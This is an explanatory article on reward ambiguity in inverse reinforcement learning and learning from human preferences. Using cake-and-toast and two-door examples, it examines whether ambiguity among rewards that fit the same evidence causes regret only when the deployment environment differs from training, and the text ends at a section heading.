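# Does reward ambiguity matter only when deployment differs from training?

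## What is reward ambiguity, and what can differ between training and deployment?

Reward ambiguity, also called partial identifiability, means that several reward functions fit the same evidence about what someone wants. A reward function is a rule that gives a numerical score to each step of a task. In reinforcement learning, an artificial agent searches by trial and error for the behaviour with the highest total score, so the reward function largely determines what the agent ends up doing. The rule for chess is easy to write, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Driving is harder because someone would have to specify exactly how to trade off everything that matters on the road, as Abbeel and Ng (2004) noted in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers therefore often have a machine infer the reward function from what people do or from which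 of two results they prefer. Such evidence almost never singles out one reward function.

Researchers disagree about how much reward ambiguity matters. The choice among rewards that fit the training data may make no difference if the agent works in exactly the conditions in which it learned, but it may matter a great deal if the conditions differ.

### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which describes an agent that acts, sees the result and acts again. For example, a robot might have to put something on the table for tea. The *state* is the current condition of the kitchen, such as batter in the bowl, cake in the oven or cake on the table. In each state the robot can take certain *actions*, such as lighting the oven or slicing bread. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state, including the chance that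 baking burns the cake. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The *starting states* are the states in which the robot may begin. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward is multiplied by γ for each step of delay.

The last part of the model is the reward function. Some papers let the score depend on the state alone, and others on the state and the action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) also lets it depend on the next state. This choice affects how much we can learn from the evidence. Everything in the model except the reward is the *environment*. This definition follows *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), but adds the starting states.

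A *policy* is a complete rule for acting: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. The *value* of a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from following it,

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward one step later, and E the average over chance. A policy with the highest possible value is *optimal*. *Regret* is the shortfall of any other policy: the value of the best policy minus the value of the one the agent follows, with both counted in the true reward.

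Suppose the robot can serve toast immediately for a reward of 6, or bake a cake for a reward of 10 that arrives after three steps. The task ends once the robot has served either one, and γ is 0.9. The cake is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, which is more than 6, so baking is optimal. A robot that always makes toast has a regret of 1.29.

### Learning a reward from people

Reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward function, while *inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its first formal treatment. Every such algorithm needs an assumption about how the expert's preferences lead to actions, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) calls a behavioural model. The simplest assumption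 is that the expert acts optimally. Another is the *softmax expert*, who takes every action with some probability and better actions more often. This expert chooses nearly at random between two options that are close in value, but almost always picks the better one when they are far apart. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, with a model of 360 million parameters, to infer travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

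Many tasks are hard to demonstrate but easy to judge, so researchers ask people to compare examples of behavior. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and chose the better clip. The algorithm assumes that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)), where A and B are the total rewards in each clip, and adjusts the reward function until these probabilities match the answers. The paper compares this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' points gives the odds of one beating the other. An average comparison took a person three to five seconds, and whole experiments needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Developers of language models use the same method, with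 the prompt as the state and the response as the action, and people choose between two responses (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Many methods treat each prompt as a separate one-step problem, so no response leads to a further state and the transition dynamics play no role.

### Why the evidence leaves a set of rewards

Ng and Russell observed that any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then collects a total of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Amin and Singh add that as long as the expert acts optimally, no further observations, even in other environments, can rule out the zero reward.

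Sensible rewards also fit the data. Suppose an observer knows that toast is worth 6 and sees an optimal expert bake the cake. The observer can conclude only that the cake is worth at least 6 / 0.729, or about 8.23, so rewards of 10, 15 and 1,000 all fit. Watching the expert bake a thousand more times would not narrow the range, because baking is the better choice under every one of these rewards. The *feasible set* is the set of all rewards consistent with the data or, in the words of *Reward Compatibility* (2025), "the entire set of objectives that the expert may be optimizing". Better statistics will not reduce it to a single reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to the model itself, not to any particular way of estimating the reward.

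A softmax expert's behavior reveals more about its reward. If the observer knows how noisy the expert is, the share of afternoons on which the expert makes toast reveals how much better the cake is, namely 1.29. This rules out the zero reward, under which the expert would make toast and cake equally often. But the two rewards still only have to satisfy one equation, 0.729 × cake − toast = 1.29. A cake worth 10 with toast worth 6 satisfies it, and so does a cake worth 2 with toast worth 0.168. These two pairs are *observationally equivalent*, meaning they predict exactly the same data in the training environment, however much the observer collects. When the expert is optimal, the zero reward belongs to the feasible set because it is consistent with what the expert did, but it is not observationally equivalent to the true reward because it does not predict that behavior.

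Human comparisons also leave the reward ambiguous. Only the difference between two responses' scores affects the predicted odds that a person prefers one to the other, so adding the same bonus to every response to a given prompt doesn't change the predictions. Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned rewards to have an average of zero because their data could not determine the rewards' absolute level.

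Some of this ambiguity is trivial. For tasks that go on for ever, with a reward attached to each state, Amin and Singh prove that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment. Scoring four states 1, 2, 3 and 4 is therefore equivalent to scoring them 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability. They call the ambiguity *experimental* when the right experiment could resolve it. For example, watching the expert in a different kitchen could show whether a cake is worth 10 or 15 when toast is worth 6.

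### What can change

Deployment is when the agent does its job using the reward it learned. Five things may then differ from training.

- The dynamics. The new oven takes five steps instead of three. Engineers meet this whenever they gather demonstrations in a simulator and then run the robot in the real world, a case that Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give as a common example.
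- The starting states. The robot arrives to find the batter already in the bowl, or no flour in the house. For a language model that treats each prompt separately, a new mix of prompts is a change of this kind.
- The available actions. There is a freezer with a pizza in it, which the old kitchen lacked. Actions can also disappear. Lazzati and Metelli allow for a limit on cost in the new setting, which takes away some courses of action that the expert was free to choose.
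- The discount factor or the horizon, which is the number of steps the task lasts. The guests may be in a hurry.
- The procedure that optimises the reward. A more thorough algorithm may find a plan that a weaker one missed. With language models, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, and as Liu and colleagues explain, one number sets how strong that penalty is. Turn it down and the same learned reward produces different responses to the same prompts.

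A *shift* is a difference between training and deployment in the dynamics, the starting states, the available actions, or the discount factor and horizon. A new optimiser is not a shift, because the kitchen stays the same. Whether a new optimiser can still do harm is a separate question.

Shifts often take the agent into situations for which nobody collected evidence. The data's *coverage* is the set of states and actions that appear in the training data. An optimal expert who always bakes provides very little coverage, because the observer never learns what this person does with a pizza.

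### The two positions

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, compare the two cases using the example of a robot that an expert has shown how to bake a cake in one particular kitchen. If the designers know that the robot will work in that same kitchen, they only need to guarantee that it behaves correctly there. If two rewards lead to the same behaviour in that kitchen, it does not matter which one the robot learns.

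Skalse and colleagues note that if a learned reward is needed only to compute an optimal policy, and the environment stays fixed, any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one will do. Ambiguity among those rewards is then harmless, and they work out mathematically which rewards those are. Whether ambiguity matters also depends on the purpose. Skalse observes that someone who wants only to copy an expert can use inferred preferences that aren't the expert's real ones, as long as they help with the copying, while someone who wants to understand what the expert is after needs the real ones.

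The reply is that a new kitchen may offer options that never came up in the old one, and two rewards that agreed before may disagree there. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that a designer who plans such a move has to make sure the candidates include the true reward, not just one that gives the same behaviour in the first kitchen. Lazzati and Metelli make the same point about the feasible set, whose rewards can lead to different optimal policies in the new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of data, a change in the dynamics alone can leave a learned reward with no guarantee. The strongest version of the reply is that no agent ever works in exactly the kitchen it learned in, because something about the world, the situations that arise, the agent's powers or the length of the job will be different.

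Some people infer rewards specifically to predict behavior under changed conditions. Economists have their own version of inverse reinforcement learning, called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has seldom varied it much. Gillingham and colleagues inferred Danish car owners' preferences from their behavior under the high tax, then calculated what the same people would do under other tax rates.

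Suppose toast is worth 6 and the expert baked a cake, which fits a cake reward of either 10 or 15. In the old kitchen both rewards lead to baking, so a robot with either has no regret. In a kitchen whose oven takes five steps, the cake is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90 under the first reward and 8.86 under the second, so the robot makes toast if it learned 10 and bakes if it learned 15. If the true reward is 15 and the robot learned 10, its regret is 2.86. This is a *distinguishing shift*, a shift to situations in which observationally equivalent rewards make different behaviour best. Many shifts are not distinguishing. If the robot has the old oven but only two steps before the guests leave, no cake can be ready in time, and the best policy changes to making toast under both rewards.

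## Why should ambiguity be harmless if nothing changes?

The argument for harmlessness is that only the policy acts in the kitchen. If every reward that fits the evidence leads to a policy that is optimal under the true reward, the robot has no regret. This argument assumes unlimited data, a correct model of how the expert behaves, an optimiser that finds the best policy, and a robot that works in the environment where it learned. Under these assumptions, harmlessness is a mathematical claim, and it holds for most of the data that people use.

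### Data sources and uses

Skalse and colleagues make the claim precise by treating both the evidence and the purpose as functions of the reward. A *data source* f takes a reward function and returns the data that someone with that reward would produce under unlimited observation. For a softmax expert, f(R) is the probability of each action in each state. A *use* g takes a reward function and returns whatever the designer wants from it, such as the optimal policies for this kitchen. If the true reward is R\*, the learner observes f(R\*) and, if it is any good, ends up with some reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R\*). The designer is content as long as g(R′) = g(R\*). So the ambiguity of f is harmless for g exactly when, for every pair of reward functions,

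f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

An optimal expert bakes whether a cake is worth 10, 15 or 1,000, so all three values give the same f. They also give the same g if g is what the robot should make this afternoon, and the ambiguity is then harmless. But if g is how much this person would pay a baker when the oven breaks, the three values give very different answers, and the ambiguity is a serious problem. How bad an ambiguity is therefore depends on what the reward will be used for.

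The dynamics and discount factor of the training kitchen shape what the expert does, so they help determine f. Those of the kitchen where the robot will work help determine g. "Nothing changes" means that the two kitchens are the same.

### What the expert's behaviour fixes

Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards produce the same behaviour in a softmax expert if and only if some combination of potential shaping and successor redistribution turns one into the other.

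Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to every state, with 0 for states in which the task is over, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Along any path, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second step's −Φ(s₁) becomes −γΦ(s₁) after discounting, so the two Φ(s₁) terms cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on what the agent does. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. A softmax expert's choices depend only on the differences between those values, so they don't change. The per-prompt bonus that human comparisons of responses can't reveal is a simple case of this, because it raises the reward of every response to a prompt equally.

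Successor redistribution requires random outcomes. Suppose that taking the cake out of the oven gives a good cake nine times in ten and a burnt one otherwise. A reward of 10 for a good cake and 0 for a burnt one averages 9. So does a reward of 8 for a good cake and 18 for a burnt one, even though it implies that the person prefers burnt cakes. The agent can only choose whether to take the cake out, and that is worth 9 on average under either reward.

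These two operations account for all the ambiguity. As with the cake and the toast, the observer can use the expert's action probabilities to work out how far each action falls short of the best one in the same state, but not how good the best one is. That leaves one free number per state, and changing these numbers is potential shaping. Once the numbers are fixed, the observer can calculate each action's average reward, but not how that reward is spread over the possible next states. The other operation changes only this spread.

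Neither operation changes which policies are optimal in the training environment. Skalse shows that the learned reward and the true one rank all policies in the same order, and concludes that the ambiguity of softmax models is "unproblematic" when there is no shift and the model of the expert is right. The differences in value between policies also stay the same, because shaping subtracts the same quantity from every policy's value. An agent that follows a suboptimal policy therefore has exactly the same regret under both rewards. Misjudging the expert's noise level does not change the order either, because it only multiplies all the rewards by a positive constant.

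An optimal expert reveals less, because the observer learns only which actions are best in each state, not how much worse the others are. To construct a reward that fits, you can choose any value for each state, then choose rewards so that the best actions attain that value exactly and all the others fall short of it. Skalse and colleagues call changes from one such reward to another optimality-preserving transformations. These can reorder the inferior policies. For example, someone who always bakes gives no clue whether toast is better than raw batter. But the optimal policies stay the same, which is all the argument needs. Skalse remarks that this is perhaps obvious, since an optimal policy contains the information needed to construct one. The result assumes that the observer sees every action that ties for best in every state, which real demonstrations seldom provide.

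In a fixed environment, most other common data sources also pass the test for computing an optimal policy, including numerical scores for whole episodes and the noisy comparisons that language-model developers rely on. The exception is comparisons from a person who never makes a mistake. Suppose this person always prefers a good cake to toast and toast to a burnt cake. Rewards of 10, 6 and 0 fit these choices, and so do 10, 9.5 and 0. If baking succeeds nine times in ten and we ignore the delay, it is worth 9 on average, which is better than toast under the first set of rewards and worse under the second. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the outcomes, which isn't enough to decide whether to risk baking. If a judge errs more often when two outcomes are close, the error rate also reveals the size of the gaps.

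### Two doors

In a minimal example, an agent stands in a corridor and can turn left into room L or right into room R. In either room, its only action is to finish. Under the true reward, finishing in room R gives 1 and everything else gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning right is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and turning left is worth 0.

Now shape this reward with Φ(room R) = 1 and Φ = 0 everywhere else. The agent collects these amounts:

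| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Finish in room R | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Turn left | 0 | 0 |
| Finish in room L | 0 | 0 |
| Total value of right, from the corridor | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total value of left, from the corridor | 0 | 0 |

These two rewards describe very different goals: one rewards getting the job done in a particular room, and the other rewards turning right regardless of what happens afterwards. An optimal agent turns right under both. A softmax expert whose odds are the exponential of the difference in value turns right 71 per cent of the time under both, so watching it for longer won't reveal which reward it has. Values of Φ(room R) other than 1 give the same total. With Φ(room R) = −100, turning right gives a reward of −90 and finishing there gives 101, so the discounted total is still 0.9.

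An agent that learned any of these rewards instead of the true one has zero regret, as long as the right-hand door still leads to room R.

### Copying without knowing why

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) reaches the same conclusion by studying an agent that does a series of tasks for a person. The person gives a demonstration only when the agent's policy is worse than the best one by more than a fixed margin. Each demonstration shows either the person's whole policy or how much time that policy spends in each state. When the tasks can vary arbitrarily, the paper's algorithm guarantees that the number of demonstrations grows roughly with the square of the number of states. If the environment and the goal are the same every time, the agent copies the first demonstration in every later task and never needs another, even though it never identifies the reward.

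Exact copying is more than the agent needs. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, such as whether the car has just hit something or which lane it is in, and that only the weights are unknown. For any policy, one can add up how much of each feature it accumulates over time, with later steps discounted. Call these totals the policy's feature counts, μ. The value of a policy is then simply the weights times the counts, w · μ. If two policies have counts that lie within a distance ε of each other, their values differ by at most ε for every set of weights whose length is at most 1:

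|w · μ(learner) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε.

In the two-door problem, suppose one feature records being in room L and the other being in room R. An expert who turns right has feature counts of 0 and 0.9. A learner that turns right 17 times in 18 has counts of 0.05 and 0.85, which are about 0.07 from the expert's. The learner loses at most 0.07 whatever the reward weights are, so there is no need to identify them.

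In each round, the algorithm guesses the reward weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for that guess, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above ε, and some mixture of the collected policies then matches the expert's counts to within ε. This guarantee doesn't require any of the guesses to be right. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, one of the two drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from careful to deliberately hitting as many cars as possible, and the algorithm reproduced the character of each. For a driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored the traffic, the learned weights included a small bonus for collisions, but the resulting car still stayed in the middle lane all the time and collided about as often as the demonstrator had. The textbook *Principles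 of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents matching the counts without identifying the true weights as the answer to reward ambiguity.

The guarantee depends on the features. If the expert cares about something that no feature records, the learner can lose an amount proportional to what the features miss. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) points out that the bound also assumes the features are scaled correctly. A gap between counts that looks negligible in the learner's units may be large in the units that matter to the expert. Feature matching therefore removes the need to know the weights, but leaves the smaller problem of choosing the right features and scaling them correctly.

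### Is the reward then dispensable?

The argument also implies that when reward ambiguity is harmless, the agent doesn't, in principle, need to learn a reward. In the framework of data sources and uses, suppose that the condition holds, so that all rewards that fit the data give the same answer g. Then the data already determine the answer, and one could in principle write a table that maps each possible body of evidence directly to the right policy, without using a reward function. Conversely, if such a table exists, ambiguity is harmless.

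A theorem in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) strengthens the objection. The standard way to copy an expert is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy on recorded pairs of states and actions, as one would train a classifier. The paper shows that cloning is itself a form of reward learning, in which the reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it, times a constant for the noise. For the expert who turns right 71 per cent of the time, that gives −0.34 for turning right, −1.24 for turning left, and 0 for finishing in either room. The two turns differ by 0.9, as they should. This reward is also a potential shaping of the true one, with Φ(corridor) = 1.24 and Φ(room R) = 1. So a reward that only records the expert's behaviour fits the data perfectly, and by the argument's standard an inverse reinforcement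 learning algorithm could correctly return it.

That settles what the data determine, but not how a learner with limited data and computing power gets from the data to the policy. A reward can help with that step even when nothing changes between training and deployment.

One reason is that experts are imperfect. A faithful copy of the 71-per-cent expert turns left 29 per cent of the time, for a regret of 0.26, while an agent that learns any of the equivalent rewards and optimises it always turns right. The copier could fix this by always taking the expert's most frequent action, which works for the kind of softmax expert described so far. It fails for the *maximum causal entropy* expert, which maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Skalse notes that such an expert may take inferior actions more often than better ones. Suppose room L now offers ten ways of finishing,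 each worth 0.5, while room R still has a single one worth 1. With the bonus at the same strength as before, the ten options make room L attractive, and this expert turns left about 84 per cent of the time. A copier that takes the most frequent action goes left and gets 0.45. An agent that uses the logarithms of the expert's probabilities as its reward, and optimises that without the bonus for randomness, turns right and gets 0.9. The expert's data contained enough information to find the better action, but extracting it took the kind of calculation that inverse reinforcement learning performs.

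Limited data give a stronger reason to learn a reward instead of copying the expert. Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with simple copying in a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 blocks, a few of which carried a reward. Moves failed 30 per cent of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. The copier did whatever the expert had done in the same cell, and acted at random in cells where it had not seen the expert. It had to learn what to do in 16,384 cells, while the reward learner had to learn only 64 weights. The reward learner came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, and the copier needed far more. The comparison favours the reward learner a little, because it also knew the dynamics of the grid and could plan with them.

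The advantage can also go the other way. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis, the squared error of a learned reward shrinks in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of unknown weights and n the number of demonstrations. Cloning achieves the same rate when a policy with d parameters can describe the expert. They conclude that, leaving computing requirements aside, reward learning is preferable when the expert's goal is simple and the behaviour complicated. Cloning is preferable when the behaviour has a short description but no reward the learner can represent would produce it. For example, a habit of putting the cake in the oven at three o'clock is easier to copy than to derive from someone's preferences about tea.

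The use researchers discuss most is recovery from mistakes. A copier learns what to do in the states the expert visited, so one mistake can take it somewhere it has nothing to copy and is likely to make another. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for predicting people's travel, calls this the central weakness of cloning. If a copier errs on 1 per cent of steps in a 100-step task and gets back on track at once each time, it loses one step on average. If it never gets back on track, it loses about 37. The worst-case loss grows with the square of the task's length, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), which also proves that no method can beat cloning in the worst case if the learner has only recordings to work from. Letting the learner question the expert doesn't improve the worst case either.

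Access to the environment does help. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) compares families of imitation methods and finds that those which match the expert's rewards while running their own policy in the environment have stronger guarantees than those that work offline, whose errors can compound quadratically. When the learner drifts off course in practice, it can detect that its results no longer resemble the expert's under some candidate reward and learn to recover. A robot that has dropped an egg may have no demonstration of what to do next, but with a reward for cake on the table and a model of how kitchens work, it can plan to get another egg. A reward can therefore be useful even in an unchanged environment, but this use relies on the reward's values in situations that an optimal expert avoids, where the demonstrations constrain them least.

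So a learned reward is still useful when nothing changes. It compresses the demonstrations, corrects for the expert's noise and lets the agent plan a recovery when something goes wrong, and the ambiguity left by a softmax expert harms none of these uses. But they are rarely the main reason to learn a reward. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) treat imitation as good enough for the environment in which the expert was observed, with inverse reinforcement learning as a possible improvement. They call inverse reinforcement learning crucial once the dynamics or the discount factor differs, as when drivers give demonstrations on a closed test track and the car has to drive in a city. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for learning a reward because a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics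 it was trained on, whereas a reward can in principle be carried to new ones. It adds that the part of the reward that stays undetermined depends on the environment in which the expert gave the demonstrations.

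## Can ambiguity do harm even if nothing changes?

Reward ambiguity can do harm even if the kitchen stays the same. The argument that it is harmless in that case can fail in at least six ways. In several of them, the expert's behaviour contains all the information the robot needs, and the harm comes from the usual procedure of picking one reward that fits the behaviour and optimising it.

### Ties

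With toast worth 6, the lowest cake reward consistent with an optimal expert choosing to bake is 6 / 0.729. If the learner infers exactly that reward, baking and making toast have the same value, and a robot that maximises the learned reward may do either. If the cake is really worth 10, a robot that makes toast has a regret of 1.29. The zero reward is worse because it makes every policy optimal, so a robot could do nothing and have a regret of 7.29.

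Both rewards fit the usual definition of the feasible set. For an optimal expert, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it as all the rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal. A reward can be in this set even if every other policy does equally well under it.

Skalse and colleagues close this gap by assuming an expert who takes every optimal action with some probability. If such an expert never makes toast, then toast must be strictly worse than cake. In their formal version, a reward R fits only if there is a value Ψ(s) for every state such that

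E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that the expert takes and strict inequality for all others. The zero reward fails this test unless the expert takes every available action, and so does a cake worth exactly 6 / 0.729.

Real people have habits, so the assumption will often be false. Suppose someone values waiting for cake and having toast now equally, but always bakes out of habit. The observer then wrongly infers that toast is worse. This mistake does no harm, because the robot bakes and baking is one of the two best options. Skalse and colleagues call the consequences mild because the mistake can rule out a good action but never makes a bad one look optimal.

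Lazzati and Metelli propose a different remedy. They observe that most algorithms take an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and plan as if it were the true one. They would instead choose the policy whose worst loss across all the rewards in the set is smallest. In an unchanged kitchen, the expert's own policy has zero loss under every reward in the set, including the zero reward, because each of them makes it optimal. The evidence was therefore sufficient to choose a good policy, but the learner discards part of it by replacing the set with one of its members.

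### States the expert never visits

Recordings of an expert show what it does in the states it reaches, and an optimal expert who always bakes reaches few states. In Theorem 3.6, Skalse and colleagues work out what such recordings leave open. The inequality above still has to hold everywhere, but the expert's choices determine which actions are best only in the states it visits. In every other state, any action may be best, so the rewards there are almost unrestricted. The one remaining restriction is that if a state off the expert's path has a very high value, the step into it needs a reward low enough that the expert would still not take it.

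Suppose the expert has batter in a bowl and can pour it carefully or fast. Pouring carefully makes a cake and is worth 8. Pouring fast earns nothing and spills the batter. After a spill, one can wipe up and start again, which is worth 6, or throw the bowl out of the window, which is worth −20. Pouring fast is therefore worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so an optimal expert never does it. A learned reward might instead give 50 for throwing the bowl out of the window and −40 for pouring fast. Pouring fast would then be worth −40 + 0.9 × 50 = 5, which is still less than 8, so this reward fits every recording of the expert perfectly.

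A robot that optimises the learned reward exactly, and starts where the expert started, pours carefully every time and has no regret. But if it slips, it leaves the expert's path and throws the bowl out of the window. A robot loses 8 − 5.4 = 2.6 from a spill if it optimises the true reward, and 8 + 0.9 × 20 = 26 if it optimises the learned one. If it slips once in a hundred pours, its expected loss rises from 0.026 to 0.26 per pour.

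If the kitchen made everyone spill once in a hundred pours, the expert would spill too, and unlimited recordings would show it wiping up. So the slip has to be the robot's own. The robot may have a clumsier hand than the expert, so that the same actions lead to states with different probabilities, which is a shift in the dynamics. But it may also have an imperfect planner, or still be learning by trial and error, and then it can leave the expert's path even though neither the kitchen nor the hand has changed.

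A softmax expert removes most of this problem because it sometimes takes every action. Skalse and colleagues show that its recordings determine the reward except for potential shaping, successor redistribution and the rewards of steps that nobody can reach from the starting states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a similar result for tasks with a fixed length and much more general sets of states and actions. Apart from shaping, the reward is undetermined only where the expert never goes.

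These results assume unlimited data, and the amount needed can be very large. If the gap between the two ways of pouring is 2.6, a softmax expert whose odds of pouring slowly are the exponential of the gap pours fast about 7 per cent of the time, so its recordings soon show how it deals with a spill. If the exponent is five times larger, the odds are exp(13) and the expert pours fast about once in 440,000 pours. Any realistic set of its recordings would look just like an optimal expert's and leave the same freedom off the path.

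### Rankings from a judge who never errs

As the choice between toast and a risky cake showed, error-free comparisons reveal only the order of outcomes, and the resulting loss can be large. Rewards of 10, 1 and 0 fit the same ranking as rewards of 10, 9 and 0. An even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worth 5 in both cases, which is more than the middle outcome is worth in the first case but less than it is worth in the second. An agent choosing between the gamble and the middle outcome therefore loses 4 in expected reward if it has the wrong one of these two rewards.

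Skalse and colleagues attribute the problem to chance. Without chance, each plan from a given starting state leads to a single outcome, so an agent that knows the full ranking of outcomes can follow the plan that leads to the top-ranked one.

A ranking can also reveal how far apart rewards are if the judge compares sequences of steps. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, there is one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives 1 + γ, the same as taking the second action once, so the judge ranks the two sequences as equal. That tie fixes the ratio between the rewards, and only their overall scale remains unknown. In another of their examples, only one step has any reward, and any positive value for it fits the ranking. How much an error-free ranking reveals therefore depends on which sequences the environment allows.

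A judge's errors also show how far apart outcomes are in value, but Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on the exact form of the errors. Under the standard model, a judge prefers an outcome worth 1 to one worth 0 about 73 per cent of the time, and an outcome worth 9 to one worth 0 about 99.99 per cent of the time. A judge who gets one comparison in ten wrong, however far apart the outcomes are, would choose the better outcome 90 per cent of the time in both cases, revealing only their order.

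Another option is to have people judge decisions instead of outcomes. In the usual model, a person compares the total reward in two clips, so a clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket beats a clip of someone keeping the money. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that the person instead compares how far the choices in each clip fall short of the best available ones. Buying the ticket then loses, because it was a bad decision that happened to pay off. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, and that the usual model has no such guarantee when judges make no errors. Their model requires people to recognise good decisions, which they acknowledge is less realistic where people lack expertise.

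A version of the gamble problem arises for language models even when each response has a certain outcome. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) contains a proof about two versions of a model that differ on just two prompts, with each version better on one of them. Two people can rank the answers to each prompt identically but prefer different versions because they disagree about which prompt matters more. So no method that uses only rankings can always pick the version a person prefers. The proof assumes that no third version does well on both prompts, since both people would want that one. The paper proposes measuring how much a person would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, which gives the difference in reward directly.

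Comparisons can also fail to reveal a part of the reward that matters when tasks vary in length. Knox and colleagues make the usual assumption that the two clips in each comparison are equally long. Adding a constant b to the reward for every step then adds the same total to both clips, so the judge's answers cannot reveal b. This ambiguity is trivial for tasks that go on for ever, but not when the agent's choices affect how long the task lasts. The toast takes one step and the cake four, so adding b makes the toast worth 6 + b and the cake worth 7.29 + 3.44b. With b = −1, the toast is worth 5 and the cake 3.85, so the robot makes toast when it should bake the cake. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* therefore treats such constants as harmless only when the length of the task is fixed or otherwise controlled. Skalse and colleagues' more favourable result for noisy comparisons assumes that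 the judge can compare clips of any length, even a single step with an empty clip.

### Optimisers that stop early

Two rewards can agree on the best policy and disagree about everything else:

| Policy | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 9 |

An exact optimiser chooses A under both the true reward and one that swaps the values of B and C. But an optimiser that stops once it is within 1 of the best may choose C under the swapped reward, even though C is truly worth nothing. Under the true reward, it would lose at most 1, by choosing B. An optimal expert who always chooses A doesn't reveal the order of B and C, so the data are consistent with both rewards.

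Ruling out ties does not help much here. A cake worth 8.24 is strictly better than toast worth 6, but discounting shrinks the difference to 0.007, so an optimiser that ignores differences below 0.01 will treat them as equal.

Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not just the set of best ones, because reinforcement learning algorithms often have no guarantee of finding the best policy. But even the right order may not be enough. If the learned values of A, B and C were 10, 9.9 and 9.8, the order would be correct, but an optimiser that stops within 1 of the best could still choose C. If the learned reward also preserves the differences in value between policies, as it does when the data come from a softmax expert whose noise level is known, then a policy within 1 of the best learned value is also within 1 of the best true value.

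This protection is also limited, because real optimisers respond to more than total value. In the two-door problem, a planner that looks only one step ahead compares 0.9 with 0 and turns right if Φ(room R) is 1, but compares −90 with 0 and turns left if Φ(room R) is −100.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found this dependence on the optimiser in practice. A reward that gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise is often hard to learn from, so engineers usually replace it with one that gives more frequent feedback and adjust it until training goes well. Computational experiments showed that rewards could be overfitted to a particular learning algorithm and its settings, and a study of experts designing rewards found the same. The experts also tended to judge each action on its own, although the algorithms maximise total reward, so some of their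 rewards described the wrong task. People wrote these rewards by hand, so the study is only indirect evidence about inferred ones. But an algorithm responds to the reward values whatever their source, and two rewards that are equivalent on paper may lead to very different training results.

### Adding another objective

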